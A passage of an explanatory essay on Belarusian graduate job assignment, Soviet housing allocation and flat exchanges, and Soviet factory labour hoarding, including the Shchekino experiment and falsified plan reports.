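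By 2010 few people were openly refusing. Euroradio's *Assignment “evasion” goes up in price by 23 millions in four years* reports that the refund for evading assignment at Belarusian State University had risen from about 17 million roubles to 40 million. At the pedagogical university in Minsk, 910 graduates were assigned posts that year. Sixty-nine of them went on to a master's degree, 16 went into the army, one was on maternity leave and two did not arrive. The university did not fine people automatically. The year before, it had waited for a graduate who broke her leg on holiday, and she started work in October.

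Two missing graduates out of 910 is very few, probably in part because of the rising refund. But the figure comes from the university's own staff department and covers only the first months. It also doesn't show which graduates had married or found a friendly employer before the commission met.

### The rules now

Article 72 of the Education Code, last amended in December 2024, covers graduates who studied full-time at public expense, including those whose places the state funded for at least half the course. People with a first degree or a technical college diploma must work in their assigned posts for two years, and those from vocational schools generally for one. Separate rules apply to students with targeted-training contracts, who have agreed in advance to work for a particular organization.

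The procedure in Belarus's Council of Ministers' Resolution No. 572 (2022) resembles the Soviet one. Employers send in requests, the college draws up a plan, and students see it a month before the commission meets. The commission decides by open majority vote and can assign a student who doesn't attend. It has to consider the available posts, grades, internships, health, family and the student's own wishes, which come last on the list. It must also consider whether the student has shown an "active civic and patriotic position", which gives the commission a lawful way to treat a politically inconvenient graduate worse.

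Belarus has written into law some of what the Novosibirsk teacher did informally. The commission grants an employer's request for a particular graduate if the graduate did an internship there, if the graduate is on the state's registers of gifted young people, or if no other posts are left. A student who wants a certain job can therefore try to get an internship with that employer and then persuade it to request them by name in a letter. The rule is public, but it still favours people who can arrange a good internship.

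Of the old excuses, the code gives more weight to pregnancy and young children than to marriage. A pregnant woman, or a parent of a child under three, should get a post near home if there is one, and the commission can offer another post only with their consent. A graduate whose spouse lives and works in Belarus has to take whatever is available if there is no post near the spouse, and in some cases the employer who ordered the graduate must agree before the commission makes an exception. Marrying a man from Minsk is therefore no longer a sure way to stay there. Parental leave taken during the compulsory period counts towards it if the graduate wishes, so a graduate can spend much of the two years at home with a baby.

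The employer has one month from signing the contract to confirm to the college that the graduate has arrived, according to a handout on young specialists' rights. A graduate who leaves without good reason owes the state the cost of their education. Stolin District Executive Committee's *Will a public sector employee be required to reimburse the state* (2026), a notice from a local government in the Brest region, lists assigned graduates among those who may have to repay this cost.

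### What the numbers show

The fullest recent figures come from *They don't ask you. They assign you* (2026), a report by a Belarusian youth organization that campaigns against compulsory placement. The organization says that 98,000 graduates of universities, colleges and vocational schools got assignments in 2024, 74.4 percent of them in the state sector. Graduates who refuse have to repay the equivalent of 6 to 12 monthly salaries, and do not know the exact sum in advance. The organization also says that commissions disproportionately place women in low-paid sectors, and that students still use sham marriages, and now fake jobs, to avoid a posting.

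They report that 42.5 percent of graduates in the Brest region did not keep their first assigned job. This figure alone does not show that the system failed, because the published summary gives no year and does not separate graduates who left early from those who served their term and then moved on, as the law allows. If most left after two years, employers got what the law promised them but did not persuade graduates to stay. The organization asks the government to publish how many graduates are still in their posts after one, three and five years, which would show whether most leave before or after completing their term.

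The official figure for 2026 is lower. The state-aligned television channel ONT (2026) reported in *Employment by Assignment* that about 60,000 assigned graduates would start work on 1 August. The number may have fallen since 2024, or ONT may have counted only those starting that day, while the campaigners counted everyone assigned during the year.

### The government's defence

ONT presented assignment as a way for young people to enter a profession without stress. Graduates receive a settling-in payment equal to their last student grant, compensation if they move to another area, and housing or help with the rent. Public bodies add monthly bonuses, and each newcomer gets a mentor. *Ladder to the Future*, an article by Azanovich (2026) in the state newspaper SB. Belarus Segodnya, calls the system a "mechanism of stability" in turbulent times.

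The government also argues that graduates owe the state something. In 2023 Ihar Siarheyenka, the head of Lukashenka's administration, applied this even to students who pay fees, saying that they cover only 40 percent of the cost of their education. *Head Of Lukashenka Administration*, on the opposition news site Charter 97, reports that he confirmed plans to assign fee-paying students and to lengthen the compulsory term for the rest. Some students told the site that they would rather not defend their final project, since the state could not assign someone without a diploma.

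The government has not carried out the most far-reaching plan, a five-year term for all graduates. *Right to Work*, an annual review by the Belarusian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, reports that the term was not introduced in 2024, though compulsory placement continued to expand. The group's review of 2025 still classes placement with forced labour. On 16 March 2026 the Council of Ministers amended the rules on targeted training.

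Pressure for more compulsion continued that month. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *belarus Legalizing Serfdom Amid a Labor Shortage* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of Belarusian companies could not fill their vacancies, and that a business council had proposed stronger graduate placement and protection against rivals who poach staff. The service is hostile to the Belarusian government, as the report's title shows. But a labor shortage would give employers a reason to want assigned graduates, just as it gave Moscow's building firms a reason to want limit workers.

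Compulsion may also make the shortage worse. The youth organization says that the threat of placement is one reason young people study abroad. The figures for graduates who failed to arrive at their posts don't include students who left the country at seventeen.

### How Russians of different ages judge the old system

Petrova and Sitnikova interviewed 90 working people in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod between November 2023 and January 2024. They coded each person's view of Soviet assignment as negative (1), neutral (2) or positive (3).

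| Age | People interviewed | Assigned to a post themselves | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 36–50 | 25 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 22–35 | 45 | 0 | 1.95 |

People aged 36 to 50 approved of assignment almost as much as their elders, although hardly any of them had been through it. Many had looked for their first jobs in the 1990s, when assignment had ended and the economy was in deep trouble. Petrova and Sitnikova find them even more nostalgic than the oldest group, and suggest that this is because they had never been assigned a post themselves. The older people remembered the security, but more than a third of them also mentioned how far away the posts were.

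The youngest group cared most about choosing for themselves, and liked the idea of bringing assignment back even less than the original system (1.86). A 27-year-old engineer said that people should do what they want, even if that means drinking beer and not working. Some interviewees wanted assignment only for certain professions. A 59-year-old pharmacist pointed out that doctors all want to work in big, prestigious hospitals, but people in rural districts fall ill too.

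The survey covered only 90 people in one city, and just 14 of them had been assigned posts themselves. None was over 60, so it includes nobody who graduated in the 1950s or 1960s. It is better evidence of what Russians now associate with the system than of how well the system worked.

In April 2023, members of the Russian parliament introduced a bill to make state-funded students work for at least three years in assigned jobs. Two parliamentary committees objected, and the bill went back for revision. Critics said it would violate the constitutional right to choose one's work.

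Some of the old links between colleges and employers survived without compulsion. Horie reports that 51.6 percent of full-time graduates of Russia's public universities in 1995 received a work referral from their university, as did 50.5 percent in 2009. Since 1995 employers have also been able to pay for a student's education in return for a promise to work for them afterwards. About 11 percent of new graduates found jobs this way in 2006. A 50-year-old senior nurse in Nizhny Novgorod considered such contracts honest because the organization spends its own money and knows the person will come back.

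## Flats, waiting lists and illegal exchanges

An assigned graduate might get a dormitory bed with the job, but most people in Soviet cities had to join a waiting list for a flat of their own. In The Wilson Quarterly, the American political scientist Henry Morton recalled spending four and a half hours in a Moscow housing official's office in 1964. During that time, 31 people came to ask for a separate flat, and three succeeded, all of them very sick.

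From 1957 the state built about 2.2 million flats a year, far more than any other country. The share of urban families who lived in shared flats fell from 60 percent in 1960 to 20 percent in 1980. But between 1973 and 1982 there were six million more marriages than new flats. Many people swapped homes, paid bribes or divorced on paper instead of waiting their turn on the list.

### How a family got a state flat

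The state owned about three-quarters of urban housing. In large, older cities the local council controlled about half of the stock, while in more than a thousand newer towns industrial enterprises controlled most of it. A family could therefore apply either to the district housing office or to an employer with its own list. According to Ellison's (1984) summary of a conference paper by Morton, union or housing committees recommended applicants and the council's executive committee invariably agreed.

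In the 1960s a family could join the list if it had less than 4.5 square metres of living space per person, if its building was dangerous, or if someone there had active tuberculosis, according to Colgate University's *The waiting list for housing*. Sharing a flat with other families was not enough. The new home had to provide at least seven square metres per person. The threshold for joining later rose to nine square metres and then to twelve, so a family could move into its new flat and later qualify for the list again.

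Leningrad promised priority to long-standing residents with less than seven square metres each, to people in condemned housing and to those who had worked for many years in a local enterprise. War invalids and Heroes of the Soviet Union could go ahead of the queue. Rules that mostly dated from the early 1930s allowed senior officers and inventors extra space, and allowed writers and scholars 20 square metres above the norm of nine. A bad reference from an employer could move a family down the list.

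In Moscow, 180,000 families, or about 590,000 people, were waiting for flats in 1974. Seventy percent were on preferred lists and might get one within a few years, though priority helped each family much less because so many had it. The other 54,000 families faced a wait of a decade or longer, and they fell further behind whenever officials favoured someone new. Single people who wanted to leave their parents often could not join the list at all.

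Waits for flats stayed long until the end of the Soviet period. Glushchenko (1991), in *Moscow Debates How to Privatise Housing*, describes waiting lists of a decade or more. *How Soviet people used to literally SWAP apartments*, a popular Gateway to Russia article based partly on participants' memories, says people could wait six or seven years.

### What a cheap flat was worth

The government set rents in 1928 and never raised them, and by the 1980s they covered only a third of the cost of maintaining the buildings. Average rent in state housing was about nine roubles a month, when an industrial worker earned about 175. Private tenants paid far more. At an open-air housing market in Moscow, an American journalist saw a two-room place without indoor plumbing rented within minutes for 50 roubles a month, with a year's rent paid in advance.

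A family that paid nine roubles a month for a flat it could have let for 50 was in effect receiving about 490 roubles a year from the state, or nearly three months' pay. This estimate is rough, and private rents were probably higher than they would have been in an open market, because a few landlords served everyone the state had not housed. But even half that sum, every year for life, would have been worth a large bribe.

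Officials who allocated flats could take part of this value for themselves or pass it to their friends. In 1973 Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, complained that "a sudden telephone call" often counted for more than the waiting list, and that footballers' families got flats while others moved back in the queue. In Armenia, the directors of a semiconductor factory built 48 flats for "their workers" in the capital, 11 miles from the plant, and gave all 48 to the management.

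Bribery was riskier than blat, since a conviction brought eight years in prison. A person offering a bribe also had no way to enforce the deal. Over four years, some 40 people in Astrakhan paid a woman a total of 50,000 roubles because they had heard, wrongly, that she knew someone on the city's executive committee.

People with savings could pay legally for a flat by joining a housing cooperative. From 1977 the down payment on a two-room flat was 6,500 roubles, or 37 months of an industrial worker's pay. Even at that price, buyers far outnumbered flats, and a flat near a metro station might cost another 1,000 roubles in bribes to the cooperative's chairman and the housing inspector.

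### Swapping flats

Anyone with a state flat or room in their own name could legally exchange it for another. Most large cities published a bulletin of offers, and people also pinned notices to lamp posts, fences and bus stops. The housing authorities and each building's housing committee had to approve the exchange, according to Middlebury College.

Tenants could not legally charge for the difference between a good flat and a bad one, but the person who got the better flat often paid the other in cash. Officials suspected these payments and blocked some exchanges, but they let many through. Ellison argues that stricter control would only have enlarged the black market.

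Finding an exchange partner could take months or years. The writer Maria Arbatova, quoted by Gateway to Russia, spent six months looking at flats and met people, mostly elderly, who agreed to a deal and cancelled it the next day because they enjoyed the game. Illegal brokers (*maklers*) arranged chains of ten or even twenty families for 200 to 800 roubles a deal. The brokers risked three years in prison and the loss of their property. Some people suggested that the city exchange bureaus use computers to find matches, but officials ignored the suggestion.

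### A three-way exchange

In this invented example set in the 1970s, the Orlovs, a family of four, live in a one-room flat in the north of a city and need more space. Lidia, a widow, has two rooms in the south but wants to live near her daughter in the west. Grigory, an engineer, lives alone in the west and works in the north. No two of them can swap, because in any pair only one household wants the other's home, so a broker arranges an exchange among all three.

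| | Living space before | Living space after | Space per person | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Orlovs (4 people) | 18 sq m, north | 30 sq m, south | 4.5 → 7.5 sq m | Pay 1,600 roubles |
| Lidia | 30 sq m, south | 17 sq m, west | 30 → 17 sq m | Receives 1,300 roubles |
| Grigory | 17 sq m, west | 18 sq m, north | 17 → 18 sq m | None |
| The broker | – | – | – | Receives 300 roubles |

The exchange made everyone better off without changing the three flats' total living space of 65 square metres. Lidia had far more space than the norm. In theory the state should have moved her somewhere smaller, but Höjdestrand explains that registered tenants had a fairly secure right to their homes. Rent was so low that a smaller flat would save Lidia only a few roubles a month, so she had little reason to move until the Orlovs offered her 1,300 roubles.

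The Orlovs pay about nine months of an industrial worker's wages. A family of four that lived in an identical flat but didn't have that money would have to stay where it was.

The official application shows three households changing places and no payment. An official who wanted to stop the exchange could still find a reason, because Grigory already has more than the nine-square-metre norm and would gain another square metre. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov was refused an exchange on similar grounds before his exile in 1980. He had spent a year arranging a swap of five flats among 17 people, who he said all welcomed the move. A district housing commission approved it, but the district executive committee vetoed it on the grounds that one woman, already six square metres above the norm, would gain another three-quarters of a square metre. Ellison thinks the real reason was probably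 political.

### Divorces on paper and relatives on the register

How much space a household could claim depended on how many people had registered there. Three people in a room of 16 square metres had 5.3 each, too much to join the waiting list in the 1960s. If they registered a baby or an elderly parent, they had four square metres each and could apply for at least 28 in total. Families therefore had a reason to register a grandmother even if she would not live with them, though the sources do not show how many did so.

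Families could also use registration to keep a room. When a tenant who lived alone died, the room went back to the state. Morton retells "The Exchange", a story by the Russian writer Yuri Trifonov, in which a Moscow woman registers at the home of her husband's dying mother, whom she hates. She does this so that the family can keep the old woman's room and trade it for something larger.

A couple could use divorce to claim two homes instead of one. A Soviet legal journal described a man called Leonid, who shared one room with three family members. They joined the waiting list, and the state assigned them a three-room flat. Leonid then refused to give up the old room, saying that he and his wife had divorced. Investigators later found all four still living together in a grander home, which they had obtained by trading the new flat and the old room.

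Officials could not easily tell which divorces were false, because many couples who had really separated went on living together. Morton describes a typical shared flat where a factory worker still lived with his former wife and their daughter because he could not find anywhere else to live.

People could also use a fictitious marriage to sell a state flat. Gennadiy Meshutkin, a former *makler*, recalled that a tenant could marry the buyer, register the new spouse at the address, divorce, move out and collect the money. This was slow, and either side could back out.

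People posted elsewhere, such as diplomats and soldiers, often sublet their homes, and the Moscow evening paper printed advertisements for sublets every Wednesday. If the subtenant had a propiska, officials usually approved the arrangement at the legal fee of a few roubles, although they knew the real rent was many times higher. They tolerated this because they had no rooms to offer the subtenants.

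### Did housing follow income?

Stories like these don't show how much difference money made overall. The economist Michael Alexeev tried to measure this in the late 1980s using a survey of recent Soviet emigrants. He estimated the income elasticity of housing demand, the percentage by which a family's housing rises when its income is 1 percent higher. With an elasticity of 0.3, for example, a family that earned 10 percent more than another would have about 3 percent more housing. If officials had allocated space purely by household size, the elasticity would be close to zero among families of the same size.

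In *Market vs. Rationing*, Alexeev (1988) concluded that market forces had "partially replaced" rationing, usually through illegal or unofficial private deals. A second article that year, *The effect of housing allocation on social inequality*, dealt with the consequences for inequality.

Like other emigrant testimony, Alexeev's survey overrepresents educated people from cities. These people probably had more to trade, and more people to trade with, than workers in a town where one factory controlled the flats. So the link between income and housing may have been weaker in the country as a whole than in the sample.

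Even a strong link would not prove that people had bought their way past the list, because some high earners would have had good housing without paying anyone. The state gave more space to senior officers and scholars, and enterprises used flats to keep the workers they valued.

In *Housing demand in Russia*, Buckley and Gurenko (1998) repeated the analysis with a much richer survey from 1992, the last year of administrative allocation. They found that income had no observable effect on housing, and argued that Alexeev's estimates had been too high.

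Their result also has a weakness, because most people surveyed in 1992 had obtained their homes years earlier, and prices and wages changed sharply that year. Someone's 1992 income could therefore be a poor guide to what they had earned when they got the flat, which would make any link to income harder to detect. Buckley and Gurenko do not think the economic upheaval alone explains the difference between the two studies.

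The answer also depends on what counts as better housing. Ellison reports that several Soviet researchers saw little relation between a person's occupation and the amount of space they had, but that the rich had homes of much higher quality. A family could use money or contacts to move from a distant prefabricated block to a brick building in the centre without gaining any space. It is plausible that money mattered to some extent, as Alexeev found, but much less certain that it mattered as much across the country as among the people he studied.

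### Who gained from exchange

Swaps did correct some bad placements. After a car accident killed a young mother in Moscow, her husband's parents, who lived about 100 miles away, wanted to join him and their three-year-old grandson. After months of trying, the grandfather, a retired army officer, arranged a chain of exchanges across five cities and gave up his two-room flat for one room in Moscow. The grandparents would not have got that room through a waiting list, because by its criteria they already had a good home.

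But he managed it only with help from well-placed army colleagues and a large sum in bribes. A widower whose father was a retired farm worker would probably have had to manage alone. Morton writes that the housing market began where official allocation ended and depended largely on people's ability to pay. People also needed something to trade, which excluded those in dormitories.

Skill and time also mattered. A Moscow *makler* named Irina traded up from a one-room flat to a four-bedroom one over about ten years and a dozen moves, with the help of a fictitious divorce. A friend recalled that many of Irina's clients lost a couple of square metres in these exchange chains while she gained a few. The clients may still have got the location or the separate rooms they wanted.

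Most exchanges left the people on the waiting list no worse off, because the flats already had tenants. But a bribe to a housing official, or a false divorce like Leonid's, took a flat from the next family in line. Leonid could profit from his extra room because he could trade it, so the exchange market that helped people like the Orlovs also made cheating on the waiting list more worthwhile.

The allocation system already favoured people with rank, and exchange added an advantage for people with money. Havryliuk and Gnatiuk (2026), in *Social inequality in housing allocation during the Soviet era*, used archives and interviews to study Dnipropetrovsk, a Ukrainian city that the state had closed to outsiders and given high priority. They found marked differences between social groups in both access to flats and the quality of those flats, although the gap narrowed after Stalin.

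From 1991, tenants could take ownership of their state flats for free, however they had obtained them, and sell them at market prices. This helped many poor families, because housing made up a relatively large share of what the poor had (Alexeev 1999). People still on the waiting list had no flat to claim, and the list stopped moving as tenants took flats out of state ownership.

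## Factory managers who hoarded workers

Soviet factories used flats to attract and keep workers, including some they did not need in an ordinary month. Economists call keeping such a reserve against later demands labour hoarding. Arnot (1985), in *The Shchekino Experiment*, cites Soviet estimates that managers could have released 15 to 30 percent of their staff with little or no effect on output. Yet people in Soviet industry constantly complained of a labour shortage, which arose partly because some factories held on to workers that others needed. One Soviet writer put the number of unfilled jobs at more than two million.

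### Why a factory kept spare workers

A director's bonus and reputation depended on meeting the plan, and planners usually based each new target on the last result. A factory that did unusually well one year would therefore face a higher target the next, which gave its director less reason to perform well. This is known as the ratchet effect. A sensible director finished slightly above 100 percent of the plan and kept quiet about how much more the factory could do.

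Materials also arrived late and planners changed targets partway through the year, so a factory needed enough people to make up for lost time. One Moscow enterprise did 16.9 percent of a month's work in the first ten days, 21.9 percent in the next ten and 61.2 percent in the last ten. Khromov, who published the figures, argued that only a factory with a large reserve of labour could work like this. Local officials also called on factories to send people for the harvest, and a factory with spare workers could do so without missing its own target.

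Pay rules encouraged directors to ask for more staff. Each enterprise had a wage fund, a fixed total it could spend on pay. Granick (1979), in *Labor Markets in the USSR*, explains that planners calculated the fund by multiplying the planned number of workers in each trade by the state's pay rates, then adding a percentage for bonuses and similar payments. If a factory's approved staff fell from 100 to 90, its wage fund fell too. Even an unfilled post could be useful, because the factory could pay other workers extra to cover it and still count the post when planners set the fund for later years.

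Directors could want a long list of approved posts and still be choosy about filling them, because within a single year each worker who added nothing left less of the wage fund for the others. In 1973 employers turned away about 26 percent of the people labour offices sent to fill vacancies those employers had reported.

Ministries had little reason to expose the surplus, because they had their own targets to meet. Mirgaleev, a senior official of the State Committee for Labour, said a ministry could hide failures in production more easily if it had surplus workers. Von Geldern concludes in *Labor Reforms* that the planning system "virtually compelled managers" to understate what they could produce and overstate the labour they needed.

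### What a director lost by owning up

In this invented example, a factory has 100 workers but could manage with 90. If the director tells the planners, the factory earns a bonus of 300 roubles. The planners then treat 90 as the normal number, so the bonus is never repeated. If he says nothing, the ten spare workers help the factory meet its targets when supplies are late, which earns it 200 roubles a year in bonuses.

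| | First year | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hides the spare workers | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| He reveals them and planners revise the target | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| He reveals them and planners keep the old target | 300 | 300 | 1,500 |

A director earns 1,000 roubles if he hides the workers, compared with 300 if he doesn't. Even a director who expected to leave after two years would earn more by hiding them, because he would get 400 roubles.

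Suppose the planners promise to keep 100 as the normal number for five years. By revealing its ten spare workers, the factory can earn the 300 roubles every year, or 1,500 in total, and the workers can go to a factory that needs them.

But the director has to believe the promise. If he thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that the ministry will permanently break it, he can expect about 1,008 roubles from admitting he has spare workers, barely more than from hiding them. If he thinks the chance is one in two, he can expect about 581 roubles from admitting it and will keep his spare workers.

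### How factories competed for workers

Since the state fixed wage rates, employers in the 1930s found illegal ways to pay more, and these became permanent. *Wages, Soviet*, an encyclopedia article, reports that employers put workers on higher grades than the official handbooks allowed, paid "special" bonuses so regularly that they became part of the wage, and paid for defective goods and for piecework that nobody had done.

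A loose norm was harder to detect. Suppose the official rate was four roubles for a day's norm of 100 parts, and the manager knew that a competent worker could make 130. By leaving the norm at 100, he could pay that worker 5.20 roubles a day without changing the official rate. By the mid-1950s norms were generally loose but varied so much that, according to Chapman (1977), the basic rate had become a relatively minor influence on differences in workers' earnings.

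The government tried to regain control with a wage reform introduced in stages between 1956 and 1962. The reform raised piece rates and norms and reduced the number of pay scales. But basic rates then stayed the same for years, often more than a decade, while the government expected earnings to rise every year. Bonuses and payments for beating the norm had to make up the difference, so managers gradually regained some freedom to decide who earned more. Because the wage fund was fixed, though, a factory that raised its welders' pay had to hold down other workers' pay.

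Factories also competed for workers by offering benefits that did not come out of the wage fund, such as a flat or a nursery place. Some managers overlooked absences, and under Stalin some had sheltered runaway workers. Each factory's hoarding made discipline harder for the others, because workers who could easily find another job had less to fear from a strict foreman.

### The Shchekino experiment

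In August 1967 the government tested a promise much like the one in the example. The test took place at the Shchekino Chemical Combine, a fertilizer plant with about 6,800 workers in the Tula region, south of Moscow. The plant would have stable output targets and a wage fund that stayed fixed for several years, however many people it employed. If it cut jobs, it could use part of the saved wages to raise the pay of workers who took on the extra duties.

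The plant had cut 520 jobs by October 1968, 800 by the start of 1969 and 870 by the middle of that year. The 870 were about one in eight of its jobs. The cuts required few new machines. Of the first 800 jobs, 347 went because managers combined occupations or gave people more equipment to look after. Most of the surplus was outside direct production. Only 27 percent of the first 520 people released had been operating production machinery, and almost as many had been doing repairs and maintenance.

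Output doubled between 1966 and 1970, and output per worker rose by 140 percent. The job cuts explain the smaller part of that rise, because doubling output with the same staff would have raised output per worker by 100 percent. The plant was also adding equipment, which would normally have required 20 percent more repair workers, but it employed fewer than before.

Workers gained less than the publicity suggested. By 1969 only a little over a third of the remaining workers received extra pay under the scheme. The average supplement was about 12 roubles a month, or 9.5 percent of the planned wage, and the plant had distributed a little over 40 percent of the wages it saved. It also spent some of the savings on housing and services. Annual turnover fell from 17.3 to 10.4 percent within a year, and idle time halved.

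The people who lost their posts were fairly lucky, because a large synthetic fibre plant was being built nearby and needed several thousand workers. The combine's director, Petr Sharov, acknowledged that this meant its managers did not have to worry about what would happen to the dismissed workers.

Other plants soon copied the scheme. Eight that joined in 1968, in industries including textiles and metals, cut their workforces by an average of 13.3 percent. Most still met their planned sales increases but did not exceed them. Then 25 petrochemical enterprises cut 11.6 percent of their staff, and five textile enterprises cut 10 percent. By 1971 more than 120 enterprises with 700,000 workers had joined.

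### How the ministries took back the savings

For 1971–75, Shchekino's workers agreed to raise productivity by another 62 percent and give up a further 9.6 percent of the jobs. In return they expected wages to rise by 23 percent and the government to modernize the plant. The Chemical Ministry took two years to approve the building plans, and construction then fell behind schedule.

Meanwhile, the authorities "corrected" the supposedly fixed wage fund 17 times between 1970 and 1975, and the plant lost 4 million roubles. By 1974 productivity had grown by 34 percent but average wages by only 7 percent. In 1975 new national pay rates came in without enough money to cover them, and the plant had to cancel supplements for 1,700 workers.

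Planners did not keep the promise of stable targets either. They raised Shchekino's output targets as often as those of plants outside the experiment, and used its reduced wage fund as the starting point for the next plan. In 1976 newly built equipment failed, and the plant missed its target. Shchekino had given up its spare workers, so it had much less capacity to deal with such problems. Its workers lost supplements and part of their year-end bonus, and skilled people left for plants where the work was less intense.

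Something similar happened at other enterprises. Food plants in the North Caucasus cut 500 jobs in two years, and average wages fell because their ministry had not budgeted enough for pay. Some ministries used the money their plants had saved to pay staff at newly opened facilities. Ministries also had reason to keep the scheme small, because when they were under pressure to raise output, they could demand more from a plant with spare workers than from one that had just released them.

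New rules of January 1977 let enterprises keep half of any savings they had not yet spent. But to join, an enterprise first had to base its staffing on standard norms for its branch of industry, and many branches had no such norms. When journalists pointed out contradictions in the Chemical Ministry's instructions, the minister, Kostandov, admitted that he did not fully understand them. He said he would need to consult resolutions from five years.

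The method still spread, at least nominally. By 1978 official figures showed some version of it covering 15.5 million workers, but their enterprises released only about 180,000 people that year, little more than 1 percent. By contrast, the first plants to join had cut a tenth or more of their staff within a few years. The economist Abel Aganbegyan blamed the slow progress on the principle that "initiative is punishable".

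### What Shchekino proves

By August 1967 the planners in Moscow had changed what the Shchekino plant would gain by cutting jobs, but they knew little more about its staffing than they had in July. Within 17 months the plant had cut 800 jobs. This is strong evidence that the surplus had survived largely because directors had no reason to reveal it. Managers did learn something by studying individual jobs more closely once the experiment began, but the experiment had given them a reason to do so.

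By the early 1970s the participating plants had shown planners how few workers they needed. The authorities used this information to raise targets and cut wage funds, which left the plants worse off for having supplied it. Other directors could see what had happened.

It is less clear why the workers cooperated. A supplement of about 12 roubles for a third of the staff seems a small incentive. Granick calculates that even in the first four years, average earnings at the plant grew only 2.3 percentage points a year faster than in industry as a whole. Arnot argues that the experiment worked at first because workers felt less secure. Anyone who lost a job at the plant also lost access to its nurseries, clinics and holiday facilities. The fall in turnover fits either explanation, since people may have stayed for the extra money or out of fear of ending up somewhere worse.

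Shchekino was also a favourable place for a trial. It was expanding, the national press praised it, and Sharov became a Hero of Socialist Labour. Orekhovsky and Varkhotov (2026), who examine Shchekino among other cases in *Thought and Real Soviet Economic Experiments*, argue that Russian economic innovations still use Soviet methods that encourage the people who start an experiment to seek special advantages from it. The eight plants that joined in 1968 made similar cuts, so Shchekino was probably not just a showpiece. But they also joined early, and may have had more to gain than the average factory.

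### What managers lied about

Court and party files contain better evidence of how far managers would go to meet a target. Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, studied two sets of cases of *pripiski*, fictional goods that managers added to their reports. One set comes from a campaign in the courts in 1946–47. The other consists of 88 proven cases handled between 1943 and 1962 by the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members.

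The most common method in industry was to report unfinished work as finished. On 31 August 1943 Moroz, the director of tank factory no. 255 in the Urals, told Moscow that he had met the month's plan. The factory did not finish that work until 15 September, so at the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to do. The regional party secretary for the tank industry knew this and told Moroz to finish by 5 October. On 2 October Moroz reported that the factory had completed 100.3 percent of the September plan. The minister then awarded the factory third prize in a national competition, which angered the workers, who knew they had not earned it. They finished the September plan on 15 October.

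If other factories did the same, some of the work they seemed to do in the last ten days of a month was fictional. Harrison wonders whether managers invented the end-of-month rush to explain uneven production figures. If so, Khromov's figures for the Moscow enterprise would be weaker evidence of a labour reserve than he thought.

Managers rarely lied alone, because a buyer or a superior could easily have exposed them. The typical party case involved three people and the largest involved 76. Of the 454 people accused in these cases, 306 worked for the supplier, 38 worked for the buyer, and 85 were local party or government officials, who also looked good when local factories met their plans. In 1960, one Leningrad brewery sold another 1.7 million roubles' worth of malt, then bought a similar amount back, and both counted their sales towards the plan. Together with some other false entries,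 this took each brewery to just over 100 percent of its plan.

Harrison suspects that groups of three to five people were best at avoiding detection, because few of them appear in the court records. The evidence is thin, since party investigators found 34 groups of that size, and Harrison's breakdown of the 59 court cases omits 11, enough to make up the shortfall if they involved groups of three to five.

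The lies were often large. Among cases with usable figures, the median falsification was 22 percent of the plan in court cases and 16 percent in those from party files. These figures cover only lies that investigators caught and thought worth pursuing. Emigrants who had worked in Soviet enterprises described small exaggerations as common and large ones as dangerous, and Harrison infers that most of the small ones went undetected.

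The risk depended on who handled the case. In the four months from October 1946, the courts tried 249 people for false accounting and convicted 242. Most received long prison terms, and four were sentenced to death. The party was much more lenient, and most of its cases ended in a reprimand or demotion. Only four ended in expulsion, and only ten involved the prosecutors. Three managers at Azovstal, one of the country's largest steelworks, had obtained nearly 130,000 roubles in illegal bonuses. Prosecutors dropped the charges against them in 1949, after the party had reprimanded them and they had promised to repay the money.

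These files contain little direct evidence of hoarding. Three of the 88 party cases involved hidden stocks, and none of the categories covers hidden workers. Managers may still have overstated how many workers they needed. An inspector could count tanks but could not easily prove that a factory needed 90 people rather than 100, so asking for too many workers was a much safer way to meet the plan than inventing output. Managers who were willing to risk prison by falsifying their reports would have had few qualms about asking for extra workers.

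### How many workers were surplus

Estimates of surplus labour differ partly because they measure different things. Arnot cites estimates that Soviet machine-building enterprises employed 30 to 50 percent more people than comparable capitalist firms. In engineering, 38 percent of Soviet workers did repair and transport jobs, compared with 11 percent in similar West German plants. These comparisons measure how inefficient Soviet factories were, and not all of the extra people were idle. A factory with old machines and unreliable suppliers would have needed more repair workers even if its director had reported its labour needs honestly.

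The Soviet estimate of 15 to 30 percent is closer to a measure of hoarding, because it refers to workers a factory could release without losing output. The firmest figures come from the early Shchekino plants, which cut 10 to 13 percent of their jobs. Directors probably kept some reserve even then, which would make the true surplus at these plants larger than the cuts. But plants that expected to find little surplus had less reason to join, which would make the surplus in the average factory smaller than in those that did.

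Granick reports a Soviet study of enterprises in 1968–69 whose result does not depend on who volunteered. It found no relation between whether an enterprise had recruited its planned number of workers and whether it met its output plan. Understaffed enterprises that met their plans presumably did so because their workers put in more effort, for which they could temporarily get extra pay. If so, people in fully staffed factories were often working well below their capacity.

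At any of these rates, the surplus was much larger than the two million unfilled jobs. Soviet industry alone employed more than 30 million people by the mid-1970s, so a 10 percent surplus would have been more than three million workers. Many of them would have lived in the wrong place or had the wrong trade to fill the vacancies, and some vacancies existed only because directors had asked for too many posts.

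### Job security as a policy

Granick argues that Soviet leaders after the war accepted surplus labour, and some loss of productivity, because they had three aims that are hard to achieve together: very low unemployment, low inflation, and a near-guarantee that people could keep their existing jobs. Most Soviet writers, by contrast, treated surplus labour as waste.

Granick explains this through what happened when a factory ran short of materials and stopped hiring. About 19 percent of industrial workers quit each year, so people were always looking for work, and other factories nearby had to hire more of them than usual. Nobody at those factories lost much by hiring them, because each worker could do a little less and any bonus for higher productivity would have disappeared the next year anyway. If the factories had been able to keep the bonus for years, as Shchekino was supposed to, their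 workers would have wanted to keep numbers down. The factories would then have turned newcomers away, and unemployment would have risen.

On this view, the scheme could not spread widely without threatening full employment. Arnot sees the Soviet system very differently but agrees that such schemes could succeed only if unemployment returned. He thinks the leaders wanted more control over workers and could not get it, while Granick thinks they had largely chosen the result.

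The legal protection of jobs does not explain hoarding by itself. About 30 percent of workers left their enterprises each year, so a factory with a 15 percent surplus could in principle have eliminated it in about six months without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who left. In practice this would have taken longer, because the factory would have had to replace some of them. Still, directors who kept a surplus for years mostly did so because they wanted one.

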